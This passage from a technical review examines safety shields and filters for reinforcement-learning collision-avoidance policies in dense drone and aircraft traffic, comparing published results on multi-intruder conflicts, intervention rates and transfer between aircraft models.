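The policy therefore has to learn to avoid these situations. During training, it receives a penalty when more than one other aircraft is inside the potential conflict range and closing. The penalty grows with the closing speed and with how far inside the range the aircraft are. A single nearby aircraft incurs no penalty because the filter can handle it. The filter is off for the first half of training, and the required separation then grows from zero to its full value, so that the policy does not become overcautious.

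In a test with six simulated quadrotors, drones using a policy trained without the filter or the penalty had two or more others inside the range in 21.9 per cent of the recorded data. Training with the filter and the gradual schedule cut this to 16.9 per cent, and adding the penalty cut it only slightly further, to 15.1 per cent. Another variant reduced it to 6.9 per cent, but its drones reached an average of 1.74 of their three waypoints, compared with 2.42 for the full method.

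*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) uses a central filter to handle all the constraints together while the policy learns, and the drones then fly without any filter. This avoids pairwise conflicts in the shield, but leaves no shield to catch the policy's mistakes in flight.

### From four quadrotors to eight

Choi and colleagues trained three methods with four simulated quadrotors and tested each over 25 episodes. Of the two comparison methods, one learned a barrier function from experience and the other used a hand-designed exponential barrier. The table gives the share of recorded data in which two quadrotors were less than 0.5 m apart.

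| Method | 4 quadrotors, random positions | 8 quadrotors, two parallel lines |
|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier | 0.04% | 9.1% |
| Exponential barrier | 0% | 8.8% |
| Layered method | 0% | 0% |

The four-quadrotor test alone gives no reason to prefer the layered method over the exponential barrier. But the layout changed along with the number of quadrotors, so the other two methods might have failed because of the lines, in which start and goal positions were shuffled, rather than the number. The methods also differ in ways other than how they handle several neighbours. The learned barrier does not use the equations of motion, and Choi and colleagues say that the exponential design ignores limits on acceleration.

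The true violation rate may also be above zero, since by the 3/*N* rule, 25 episodes without a violation rule out only rates above about 12 per cent of episodes. Quadrotors are an easy case because they can stop and move sideways. In the same paper's simulations of air taxis, which can do neither, some near collisions still occurred with the layered method.

Conflicting constraints can also delay quadrotors, which a test that counts only collisions would not detect. In a flight test, three small drones had to pass through two shared waypoints. With the layered method, they finished in 12.95 seconds. When they flew with the filter but used a policy trained without it, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using. That drone had to go round again, and the run took 25.29 seconds.

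### Using ACAS X tables against several intruders

TCAS and ACAS X were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and Choi and colleagues point out that planning further upstream usually keeps a third aircraft away. With several intruders, a system can look up the cost of each action against each intruder separately and then combine the costs, for example by adding them or using only the highest.

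Both shortcuts are flawed because each cost in the table assumes that, from the next second onwards, the ownship will do whatever is best against that one intruder. A left turn might have a low cost against one aircraft because the ownship could then turn right, and a low cost against another because it could keep turning left, but it can't do both.

Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tables and trained a neural network to correct them. The network took the four closest intruders and the ownship's destination as input and adjusted the combined table score for each turn. They simulated 5,000 seconds of random traffic in a 10 km square, with an NMAC distance of 150 m. The table gives NMACs per 1,000 flight hours.

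| Take-offs per km² per hour | No system | Tables, worst intruder | Tables with learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 17.4 |

The tables performed well up to 40 take-offs and then did worse than no system. They made aircraft turn away so often that the average route became 7.7 times as long as the direct one. Longer flights put more aircraft in the air at once, which caused more encounters and more turns. The rate per flight hour understates the increase in NMACs, because at the same speed a trip 7.7 times as long takes 7.7 times as many hours. Each trip therefore had about eight times as many NMACs as with no system. With the correction, routes were only 1.6 times as long as the direct one.

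Roux and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of aircraft more cleanly. They placed two to eight aircraft around a circle 45 km across, shifted each at random by up to 5 km, and started them all towards the centre at 800 km/h. Once a second, each aircraft chose between flying straight and making a weak or strong turn left or right, using a cost table modelled on that of ACAS Xu. They compared six ways of combining the costs, with 50,000 simulations for each number of aircraft.

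With two aircraft, none of the six rules produced a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which by the 3/*N* rule puts the rate below about 6 in 100,000. With three, NMACs occurred under every rule. With more than three, the rule that adds the costs, which Roux and colleagues identify as the official ACAS Xu rule, did worse than random turns.

The best rule also changed with the number of aircraft. With three to five, it was to respond only to the closest intruder and let just one of the two aircraft turn. With more than six, it was to consider the worst intruder, weighting closer ones more heavily.

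This is strong evidence against relying on two-aircraft results, because the tables, aircraft and layout stayed the same and only the number of aircraft changed. The test is harder than real traffic, though, because every aircraft is due at the same point at the same time and none can climb or descend. Vertical instructions can also fail with three aircraft. Lee and colleagues' search found ACAS X instructing three aircraft to fly at the same climb rate.

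### Enforcing every pair at once

A shield can also enforce the constraints for all pairs together. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) does this with a barrier function measured in time. The method estimates how soon a neighbour could reach the ownship if the neighbour chased it and the ownship kept flying straight, and the filter keeps that time above a chosen minimum. A single optimisation picks the commands for the whole group, with one constraint for each monitored pair, so eight aircraft can have up to 28 constraints.

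The simulation ran eight fast jets for 50,000 seconds and compared the time barrier with a conventional barrier based on distance. The jets flew between random points on opposite sides of a sphere with a radius of 3.75 km, and a collision meant two jets coming within 200 m of each other. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | No shield | Distance barrier | Time barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
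| Collisions per 100 seconds | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Waypoints per aircraft per 100 seconds | 2.19 | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| Collisions in the whole run | 85 | 17 | 6 |
| Collisions per 1,000 waypoints | 9.7 | 6.3 | 0.8 |

The distance barrier cut collisions per second by 80 per cent but collisions per waypoint by only about a third, because its aircraft reached far fewer waypoints in the same time. The time barrier did better on both measures. When three pursuers faster than the jets tried to hit them, the collision rates were 6.69 per 100 seconds without a shield, 5.08 with the distance barrier and 2.54 with the time barrier.

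Neither barrier eliminated collisions, even without pursuers. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues explain that control limits, geometry and random disturbances can leave the optimisation with no solution, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Their results tables do not give the infeasibility rate, so it is unclear how many collisions happened this way. The time barrier also relies on a neural network's estimate, which can be too high or too low.

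The ranking also depended on the scenario. With three slower pursuers, the time barrier had fewer than half as many collisions as the distance barrier when the jets flew between random points. When the jets flew in formation, the distance barrier had no collisions and the time barrier had 0.028 per 100 seconds, or about 14 in the run. Aircraft in formation fly nearly parallel paths, so their paths rarely cross.

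### How researchers build crowded traffic

These studies built their crowded traffic in different ways.

| Study | Layout | Aircraft | Timing or density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roux and colleagues | Circle, all heading for the centre | 2 to 8 | All start together |
| Choi and colleagues | Eight air-taxi routes merging into one corridor | 8 | All depart within 60 seconds |
| Choi and colleagues | Two crossing air-taxi corridors | 16 | One departure every 75 to 105 seconds |
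| Aziz and Wei | Merging, crossing or random routes | 1 to 20 | 60 to 1,200 seconds apart |
| Li and colleagues | Random routes in a 10 km square | Varies | 5 to 60 take-offs per km² per hour |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Routes with three waypoints across a 12-nautical-mile square | 288 to 863 at once | 2 to 6 per square nautical mile |

Whether several aircraft come into conflict at once depends as much on their arrival times as on their number. In Choi and colleagues' merge, air taxis fly at about 57 m/s and must stay 1,500 ft (457 m) apart. If the eight routes were equally long and departures evenly spaced, the aircraft would reach the corridor about 490 m apart, so almost any random timing would force several of them to manoeuvre at once. In the crossing scenario, successive departures are about 5 km apart, so an aircraft would seldom meet two others at the crossing unless earlier delays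 had bunched them.

Random traffic tests group encounters only when it is dense. At 5 take-offs per km² per hour, more than half of the encounters in Li and colleagues' simulations involved just two aircraft. An evaluator should therefore report the number of intruders in each encounter, as Li and colleagues did, along with the total number of aircraft.

The other aircraft usually run the same system as the ownship, which makes coordination easier. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' policy learned to turn almost always in the same direction. That helps when every drone does it, but might not against a drone with different software. Li and colleagues trained their correction among intruders that used the uncorrected tables with some randomness. Choi and colleagues describe a version of their filter for neighbours that do not cooperate. It assumes the worst manoeuvre, so it has to intervene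 earlier.

Some simulation choices hide conflicting constraints by giving aircraft an easy escape. Ribeiro and colleagues started all the drones at one altitude. With only turns and speed changes, the policy had more losses of separation than a good hand-designed method. When it could also climb and descend, it spread the drones over effectively three layers and matched that method in training. In real airspace, the layers above and below may already have traffic.

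The aircraft in Aziz and Wei's simulations can hover, so a drone caught between two others can often wait. In the random-route tests, the simulator also removed any aircraft that had lost separation and could slow to a stop, because some of the random layouts had no solution unless every aircraft hovered. Those layouts might have been the most informative for testing a shield.

The hardest tests for a pairwise shield send several aircraft to the same point at the same time, at different speeds and the same altitude, where no aircraft can stop or is removed from the test. Constraints rarely conflict in sparse random traffic, on parallel routes, or when vehicles can stop at will.

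### Policies that learn one airspace layout

A policy may handle several aircraft well only on the routes it was trained on. Aziz and Wei argue that learned separation policies often overfit in this way, so they trained theirs on two routes that crossed at a new random angle in each episode, then tested it on three layouts not used in training. The table gives NMACs per episode for networks with one and three processing layers, averaged over three training runs.

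| Layout | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Three routes merging | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Three routes merging, then a crossing | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Random routes | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The smaller network transferred well. On the merge with a crossing, the larger network had nearly twice as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as in training. It had none with up to five aircraft, 0.019 per episode with six to ten, and 0.177 with eleven or more, so a test with only a few aircraft would have missed the problem.

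The smaller network's time in loss of separation, summed over all pairs, was 30 seconds per episode on the simple merge but 1,569 seconds on random routes, where changing speed alone helps less. The NMAC count was nearly the same in both.

The results support training on varied layouts, but the evidence for overfitting is indirect because the comparison lacks a policy trained on one fixed layout. The two merging tests were also easier than training in one respect, because every aircraft had a preferred speed of 110 knots. In training, preferred speeds ranged from 60 to 120 knots, and faster aircraft had to deal with slower ones ahead.

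### An experiment to settle the question

Existing studies usually change the layout, density or method along with the number of aircraft. A better experiment would replay each group encounter as pairs.

The tester would simulate dense traffic with a shielded policy and record every moment when three aircraft were close together and each pair was inside its own safe set. The tester would then run the encounter four times from each such moment: once with all three aircraft, and once with each of them removed. If all the pairs stay safe but the trio loses separation, the pairwise shield has failed because of the third aircraft.

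For every failed trio, a central planner that controls all three aircraft would search for a joint manoeuvre from the same starting point. If it finds one, the shield missed a solution, and better coordination could fix the failure. If a thorough search finds none, the aircraft were probably in a leaky corner, where each pair can stay safe but all three together cannot, and only earlier action by the policy could have helped. The planner never has to fly, so testers could run it on a ground computer for hours per case.

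The same traffic should include aircraft that cannot stop and some without a shield. The tester would repeat the runs at several densities, with and without the training penalty for being near two other aircraft. If 3,000 moments, each recorded in a separate episode, included no failures, the failure rate would be below about one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence.

If pairwise protection extends to groups, trios should still rarely fail as density rises, and the penalty should make the moments less common. If the critics are right, a larger share of trios will fail as density rises, even though the pairs replayed from the same moments remain safe.

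## What an intervention rate shows

In dense traffic, a shield may change a learned policy's commands thousands of times in a single run. Zongo and Wei argue that overriding a trained policy can undo a manoeuvre that it spreads over several seconds. If so, an intervention could cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC) instead of preventing one. This challenges a common interpretation, that a low intervention rate indicates a good policy and that each intervention averts a collision. Zongo and Wei interpret part of their own results this way. Their action filter changed few commands at most settings, which they took as a sign that the policy's commands usually met the safety condition.

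The invented crossing encounter, in which the ownship speeds up and the intruder slows down, illustrates the concern. The action filter would block "speed up" in each of the first three seconds. If both drones then held their speeds, they would pass about 109 m apart instead of 160 m, still outside the 100 m limit. But if a drone close behind the intruder made it stop slowing after two seconds, the same three corrections would reduce the separation from 134 m to 76 m, which is an NMAC. A real filter would keep correcting commands after that, which could help or hurt, so only a full simulation can show how such encounters end.

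### Two filters on one policy

Zongo and Wei ran the most direct test of the two readings. They trained one policy with accurate positions and never adjusted it afterwards, so any change in safety came from the filter. They ran 100 BlueSky episodes for each combination of settings.

They then degraded the satellite positioning on a scale from 0 (accurate) to 1. At level 1, errors could reach 60 m along each axis and 2 m/s in speed, while headings stayed correct. The errors simulated an adversary trying to hide danger by making aircraft appear farther apart than they were and moving away from each other.

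Both filters start from the same estimate of the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the broadcasts. The designer assumes a level of degradation for this estimate because nobody knows the true level in flight. The action filter tests the policy's command against the estimate, and the observation filter gives the estimate to the policy as its input.

The action filter made a negligible difference at all five assumed levels, with NMAC rates and smallest separations statistically indistinguishable from those of the policy alone. The filter changed relatively few commands at assumed levels up to 0.7. At a level of 1 with good positioning, it changed nearly all of them, but the drones were no safer. The infeasibility rate was negligible throughout, so the filter almost always had a command that met its condition.

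The observation filter worked much better. This table gives NMACs per episode with an assumed level of 0.7.

| True degradation level | Policy alone | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean over levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average smallest separation also rose, from 250 m to 375 m. With an assumed level of 0.1, the filter corrected too little, and NMAC rates stayed high once the true level reached 0.25. With an assumed level of 1, the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist, and when positioning was accurate it had more NMACs than without the filter.

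### The same results as counts

Over 100 episodes with accurate positioning, there were 2 NMACs without the observation filter and 8 with it. If the filter made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the filter does harm. Running twice as many episodes could settle whether it does. If the rates stayed the same, the counts would be 4 and 16, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 85.

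At a degradation level of 0.25, the counts are 19 NMACs against 2, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 4,500. To allow roughly for NMACs that cluster in one traffic jam, we can treat them as always coming in pairs. The comparison is then about 10 against 1, which chance would produce one time in 85. The filter also helped at every degraded level in the table, with totals of 159 against 13. These counts are approximate because the percentages that Zongo and Wei print beside the rates do not all fit whole numbers of NMACs. They also chose the assumed level of 0.7 after trying five, which may make the filter look slightly better than it is, although it clearly beat the action filter at 0.4 too.

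The choice of errors favoured the observation filter. The adversary moves aircraft apart in the data, and the filter moves them back together, roughly restoring their true positions when the assumed and true levels match. Ordinary errors among tall buildings can just as easily make two drones appear closer than they are. The filter would then move them even closer together in the data and further overstate the danger, so its benefit could be smaller with such errors.

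### Why overriding did not help

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each part looks. The action filter checks only one second ahead. The policy learned from whole flights, so its commands can make sense as a sequence even when one looks bad on its own. The action filter breaks up such sequences, but the observation filter lets the policy complete them using more cautious data.

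Their evidence for this comes from varying *α*, the barrier function's weight on closing speed. A larger *α* makes the action filter intervene in fast approaches that the policy would have resolved. At an assumed level of 0.7, the action filter's NMAC rate was moderate at *α* = 1 second. At 10 seconds it was close to the rate of the policy alone, and at 20 seconds it was higher. The observation filter did about equally well at 1, 5, 10 and 20 seconds, because shifting the two drones by up to 84 m relative to each other has a far larger effect than *α*.

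The results at 10 and 20 seconds fit the explanation, but others fit it less well. At assumed levels up to 0.7, the action filter changed few commands, so it can hardly have broken up many manoeuvres. At an assumed level of 1, it changed nearly every command when positioning was good, yet the NMAC rate was about the same as with the policy alone. If the policy's sequences were essential, replacing almost all of its commands should have caused many more NMACs. The study did not include a run without any avoidance, so it is unclear how many NMACs would have occurred without it.

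The policy also received different data under the two filters, with corrupted positions under the action filter and corrected ones under the observation filter. The observation filter may have performed better because it gave the policy better data, whatever the effect of overriding. A run with both filters would separate these explanations, but Zongo and Wei did not include one.

The researchers acknowledge that their result does not show that action filters fail in general. They designed the barrier function by hand, added it to a policy that had trained without it, and limited its corrections to three speed commands. Others have had success training the barrier function together with the policy. The researchers also note that a regulator may prefer the guarantee an action filter can offer to a better simulated score. Both filters assume correct headings, and an adversary that could corrupt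 headings might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

### An early relative that uses dropout and noise

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, built an early module for airliners that resembles the observation filter. The policy gives speed commands, as in their stress tests, and a loss of separation means passing within 3 nautical miles. Like the filter, the module changes the policy's input and leaves the choice of command to the policy, but it doesn't estimate danger. It runs the same network several times under slightly different conditions and combines the outputs.

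One part of the module makes five copies of the input, adds random noise of up to a tenth of the full scale to each, and takes the majority command. The other part runs the network five times with dropout, switching off a random fifth of the network's units each time, and draws a command from the results. With both parts active, the network runs 25 times for each decision.

Guo and colleagues trained the policy in a simple sector, A, and tested it without retraining in three more complicated ones. The table gives the average number of aircraft that crossed each sector without losing separation, over 50 simulations. The maximum appears to be 30.

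| Sector | Policy alone | Noise | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Every version of the module improved on the policy alone, but the full module did slightly worse than noise alone in all three sectors. The benefit was greatest in heavy traffic. In sector C, the full module raised the score from 18.80 to 29.20 when aircraft entered each route every 2.6 to 3 minutes, but only from 28.00 to 30.00 when they entered every 6 to 10 minutes. In sector D, about one aircraft in five still lost separation in heavy traffic.

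Guo and colleagues report no intervention rate, but a tester could calculate one by counting how often the vote differs from the command the policy would have given alone. The same method works for the observation filter if the policy is run on both the original and the corrected input. For the dropout-and-noise module, the rate would measure only how unstable the network's outputs are, because the module has no safety condition, so a rate of 5 per cent would not mean the same thing as it would for an action filter.

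### Training with the shield on or adding it afterwards

If a shield disrupts a policy trained without it, one remedy is to keep the shield on during training so that the policy learns to work with it. Choi and colleagues did this with their layered filter in the second half of training.

The clearest comparison comes from a simulated drone that flies through mazes. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate a controller that had a map. Their action filter keeps the drone's next position and speed within limits that leave room to avoid the walls. They trained some policies with the filter and some without, then flew each kind with and without it, with 108 flights for each entry in the table.

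| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Trained without filter, filter added | Trained without filter, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Each entry is the number of flights that reached the goal. Training with the filter was far better than adding it later when there was little data, but slightly worse when there was more. All six wall contacts came from policies trained with the filter on the smallest dataset and flown without it.

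With 10,000 examples, the policy trained without the filter hit no walls in 108 flights on its own, so the filter had no collisions to prevent. Adding it cut arrivals from 90 to 60. In one case the drone stopped at a bend. Its sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept producing the same command and the filter kept reducing it to zero. A tester who ran only those flights would have missed the filter's benefit, which appeared on 72 further mazes, where the same policy hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights without the filter and in none with it.

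The table also shows that policies trained with the filter came to rely on it, reaching far fewer goals when it was off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, studied this dependence in 880 trained agents that balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft, with ten random seeds for each set-up. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with a shield succeeded 92 per cent of the time with it on and 34 per cent with it off.

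Hamilton and colleagues found that agents were less likely to become dependent on the shield if they lost points for every intervention. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with this penalty had a success rate of 89 per cent with the shield and 92 per cent without it. In two dimensions, the penalty only narrowed the gap, with success rates of 73 per cent with the shield and 46 per cent without it. Whether a particular agent became dependent depended partly on the random seed. Overall, the best agents trained without a shield and lost points for breaking the safety limits. If training also has to be safe, as on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a shield with a penalty for interventions.

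*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It covers controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers removed the shield and its penalty, the interval between commands became 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor, and the cart-pole and quadrotor strayed further from their targets. Because both were removed together, the result does not show which of the two had helped.

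Some dependence may be acceptable if the shield is always on in flight, but a policy that relies on the shield is weaker when the shield has no safe command to offer or receives corrupted data. Penalizing interventions also has a drawback, because it trains the policy to keep the intervention rate low, and the rate is then no longer an independent sign of quality. A policy could get a low rate by flying well or by learning to avoid triggering the shield's test, including in situations where that test misses danger.

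Another option is to let the network choose only among manoeuvres calculated by a verified program, which makes the intervention rate zero by design. In *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism for a Formally Verified Sense and Avoid*, Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues used DAIDALUS, a NASA program that calculates turns, speed changes, climb rates and altitudes that avoid a conflict. NASA has formally verified its logic. The network only chooses which of the four kinds of manoeuvre to fly. In preliminary simulations with one intruder, it learned to change speed in most near-direct conflicts and to change altitude or climb rate when the intruder came roughly head-on. The proof covers each manoeuvre under the program's model of the aircraft, and Balachandran and colleagues do not report how often the aircraft lost separation.

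### Needed, needless, harmful and too late

Interventions fall into four kinds, depending on what would have happened without them. A tester can sort them by replaying each encounter from the moment the shield first acts, once with the shield and once without it.

| Kind | Replay without the shield | Replay with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | NMAC | No NMAC |
| Needless | No NMAC | No NMAC |
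| Harmful | No NMAC | NMAC |
| Too late | NMAC | NMAC |

The replay has to leave the shield off for the rest of the encounter. If the tester cancels only one second of correction, the shield will usually make the same correction a second later, and almost every intervention will look unnecessary. For the same reason, several corrected seconds in a row should count as one intervention.

An intervention that ends in an NMAC both with and without the shield needs a third replay, with the shield taking over several seconds earlier. If this prevents the NMAC, the shield acted too late. If no earlier start helps, either its manoeuvre is too weak for the encounter or the aircraft were already unable to avoid an NMAC. As with failures found by a search, each replay needs many repeats, so the result for each intervention is a pair of probabilities.

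It is normal for a large share of a shield's interventions to be unnecessary. A shield that acts whenever the chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) reaches 10 per cent will act unnecessarily about nine times in ten at that threshold, but it may still be worth having. Unnecessary interventions become a problem when they delay the aircraft or push them into new conflicts.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, does a rough version of this sorting, by mission instead of by intervention. A simulated quadrotor flew 180 missions through forests of tree trunks, each with and without a shield that remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and limits motion outside the camera's view. The shield reduced crashes from 130 to 40. In 98 missions the quadrotor crashed only without the shield, in 8 only with it, and in 32 both times. The benefit is clear, but the 8 missions do not prove that the shield caused crashes,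 because Lee did not fix the random noise between flights and a repeat of the same mission could end differently.

Lee also recorded which part of the system was flying at each crash. In a pilot test on 36 missions, the first version of the shield had 11 crashes, 10 of them while the shield was flying the quadrotor. Most of the obstacles the quadrotor hit were beside or behind the camera. Lee then required the shield's own backing-off manoeuvres to pass its safety checks. The revised version had 9 crashes, 7 of them under the shield's control, although the shield flew for an average of only about 7 seconds per mission. The shield did not necessarily cause these crashes, since it takes over when danger is greatest. Replays would be needed to separate harmful interventions from late ones.

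In two of the crashes, the shield clearly intervened too late. It forces a climb when the quadrotor drops below 0.8 m, but the quadrotor was descending at around 3 m/s and counted as having hit the ground at 0.3 m. It covered that half metre in under 0.2 seconds, and it takes 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command.

### What to report besides the rate

Lee reports how many seconds each rule was active per mission. For the main policy, the rule that keeps the quadrotor away from obstacles changed its commands for 12.9 seconds, the limit on motion outside the camera's view for 13.6 seconds, and the altitude rule for 0.3 seconds. A single intervention rate would not show which rules were active longest.

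**Size of the correction.** An intervention count does not distinguish a tiny adjustment from a full reversal. In the maze flights, the filter corrected about two fifths of the commands even when the policy had trained on all the data. But when Findeisen and colleagues tested such a policy on other maps, the typical rejected command was only about 2 per cent outside the permitted region. They also note that the region is stricter than necessary, so a correction need not mean that a collision was coming. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) similarly criticises most filters for using all-or-nothing logic, and says that researchers have paid little attention to how a shield should intervene. The drone study has only three speed commands, so the smallest possible correction is a change of 2.57 m/s.

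**Infeasibility before an NMAC.** An infeasibility rate averaged over all decisions can look negligible even when the filter fails before every NMAC. In Zongo and Wei's traffic, 65 drones flying for about 500 seconds make about 3.25 million decisions in 100 episodes. Suppose 20 NMACs occur and neither drone has a permitted command for the last ten seconds before each one. Those 400 decisions are only about one in 8,000. A report should therefore also give the rate for the last 30 seconds before each NMAC.

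A shield can make flights safer but slower. In Lee's test, crashes fell, but the number of missions that ran out of time rose from 5 to 42. Those missions spent more than twice as long under the limit on motion outside the camera's view as successful missions did. In the maze study, an untrained policy hit a wall on every flight without the filter and on none with it, but never reached a goal. Zongo and Wei expect their observation filter to lengthen flights but did not measure by how much.

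**Share of commands from the fallback.** Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), in *PA-SaR*, tested a shielded policy on a simulated ground robot that searches buildings for victims. The shield replaced about 37 per cent of the policy's commands with those of a fallback controller, and collisions with walls and victims fell from an average of 118 per run to zero. With the shield, the robot found all the victims in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 43 per cent for the policy alone. In a second version, the fallback took over permanently when the search stalled. The fallback supplied about 65 per cent of all commands in this version, and the robot found all the victims in 40 per cent of runs.

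The fallback alone also had no such collisions, and it succeeded in 36 per cent of runs. The shielded robot's safety therefore came from the fallback, while the policy helped it cover somewhat more ground and reach decisions faster. Dimša and colleagues could show this only because they had run the fallback alone.

### An experiment to settle the question

A decisive test could use Zongo and Wei's traffic and policy, with both ordinary random positioning errors and adversarial ones. It would run the same starting conditions in six setups: no avoidance, the policy alone, the policy with the action filter, the policy with the observation filter, the policy with both filters, and the action filter with a policy that always holds speed. If the policy did as well with both filters as with the observation filter alone, corrupted input would explain the action filter's poor result better than lost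 manoeuvres would.

Two more versions would test directly whether overriding the policy does harm. One is a placebo that changes as many commands as the action filter does, but at random moments when the policy's command already meets the safety condition. The other is an action filter that checks ten seconds ahead instead of one, tuned to intervene equally often. The tester would then replay a random sample of each version's interventions and sort them into the four kinds.

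If interventions mostly avert collisions, more interventions should prevent more NMACs, few replays should be harmful, and the placebo should make little difference. If overriding undoes the policy's manoeuvres, the placebo should cause extra NMACs, and the ten-second filter should have fewer NMACs than the one-second filter at the same intervention rate. The share of harmful replays should also grow as the filter intervenes more often.

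At the average rate of 0.24 NMACs per episode, 1,000 episodes would give about 240 NMACs for the policy alone. If the placebo raised that by a quarter, to 300, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 100. Repeating the experiment with a policy trained with the action filter on would show whether any harm comes from overriding in general or only from overriding a policy trained without the filter.

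## Whether results carry over from one aircraft model to another

Zongo and Wei tested their two filters on a single kind of drone, modelled on Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. They still suggest that correcting a policy's input, rather than overriding its commands, could work for any learned controller that has picked up safe behaviour in training. Guo and colleagues similarly say that their dropout-and-noise module can be added to any trained network without further training. Researchers who take this view see a shield as a general method and a simple aircraft model as a reasonable place to test it.

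Aviation standards bodies treat a safety result as specific to one class of aircraft, which has its own performance limits and definition of failure, and they validate again when the class changes.

The reasoning behind a barrier function applies to both quadrotors and airliners, but when the shield must act depends on the aircraft's performance.

### What the models leave out

Studies of shields use four main kinds of aircraft model.

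| Model | Example | What the aircraft can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed changes on a fixed route | Zongo and Wei's drones | Change speed by 2.57 m/s each second, between 7.5 and 36 m/s | Turns, climbs, delay in reaching the new speed |
| Double integrator | Choi and colleagues' quadrotors | Accelerate in any horizontal direction at up to 0.5 m/s² on each axis | Altitude, and the tilt a quadrotor needs before it can accelerate |
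| Fixed-wing kinematics | Choi and colleagues' air taxis | Turn at up to 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) per second, between 30 and 90 m/s | Altitude, wind, rolling into a turn, hovering |
| Full flight dynamics | Fighter jets in the JSBSim simulator | Whatever lift, drag, thrust and the control surfaces allow | Much less, but the equations are too complex for most proofs |

The second and third models both describe a point moving over a flat map, but they behave very differently near another aircraft. With the limits that Choi and colleagues give, a quadrotor at its normal 0.5 m/s can stop in 25 cm, half the separation it has to keep. An air taxi at its normal 57 m/s needs 27 seconds and about 1.2 km just to slow to its minimum speed of 30 m/s. That distance is more than two and a half times the 457 m separation it has to keep.

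An aircraft model can also be wrong within the conditions it is meant to cover. Choi and colleagues base the air taxi's turn limit of 0.1 radians per second on passenger comfort, because turning at that rate at normal speed gives a sideways acceleration of roughly half a g. They apply the same limit at every speed, but at 90 m/s it gives about 0.9 g, and the taxi would have to turn more than a third more slowly to keep passengers as comfortable. A safe set computed with this limit is therefore too optimistic for fast taxis.

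A full model of flight dynamics would avoid such errors, but it needs about a dozen numbers per aircraft, too many for a safe-set computation like Choi and colleagues'. Engineers therefore usually plan with a simple model and have a low-level controller on the aircraft follow the plan. Choi and colleagues flew their small quadrotors this way, sending a new acceleration command every tenth of a second.

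This layering is the best argument that results can carry over, since the low-level controller might hide the differences between aircraft. *BVR Sim* (2026) tested the idea in simulated air combat, where the task is to beat an opponent instead of avoiding one. A policy trained only on an F-16 was frozen and then flew four other fighters for 960 episodes each against a fixed opponent. It won 45.5 per cent of the time on average with a low-level controller suited to each aircraft, but 13.2 per cent when every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings.

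A policy can keep some of its skill on a new aircraft, but only if someone has done the underlying aircraft-specific work. The researchers limit their claim to the controllers because they could recover only summary results from an older experiment and did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more striking success. A policy trained on a simulated 0.7 kg drone, with its dynamics varied by only 10 per cent either way, avoided obstacles outdoors on a real drone of over 7 kg. But the real drone did not have to avoid other traffic, and weight may not be the property that matters most when two aircraft meet.

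### One crossing, three drones

Suppose two drones approach a right-angle crossing at 20 m/s and would arrive at the same moment. One holds its speed. The other must stay at least 100 m from the first, and it slows by 2.57 m/s each second until it reaches its minimum speed of 7.5 m/s, as Zongo and Wei's drones can.

If the drone starts slowing 11 seconds before the crossing, it is 113 m short of the crossing point when the other drone goes through. The two keep getting closer for a moment after that, to a minimum separation of 106 m. If it starts slowing 10 seconds before, the minimum separation is 94 m, which counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

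If the drone has a minimum speed of 15 m/s, as a small fixed-wing aircraft might, it falls behind the other drone at 5 m/s instead of 12.5 m/s. It also has to fall further behind, because it is still moving quickly towards the crossing after the other drone has passed. It therefore has to start slowing 26 seconds before the crossing. With the 11-second trigger, it would pass 42 m from the other drone.

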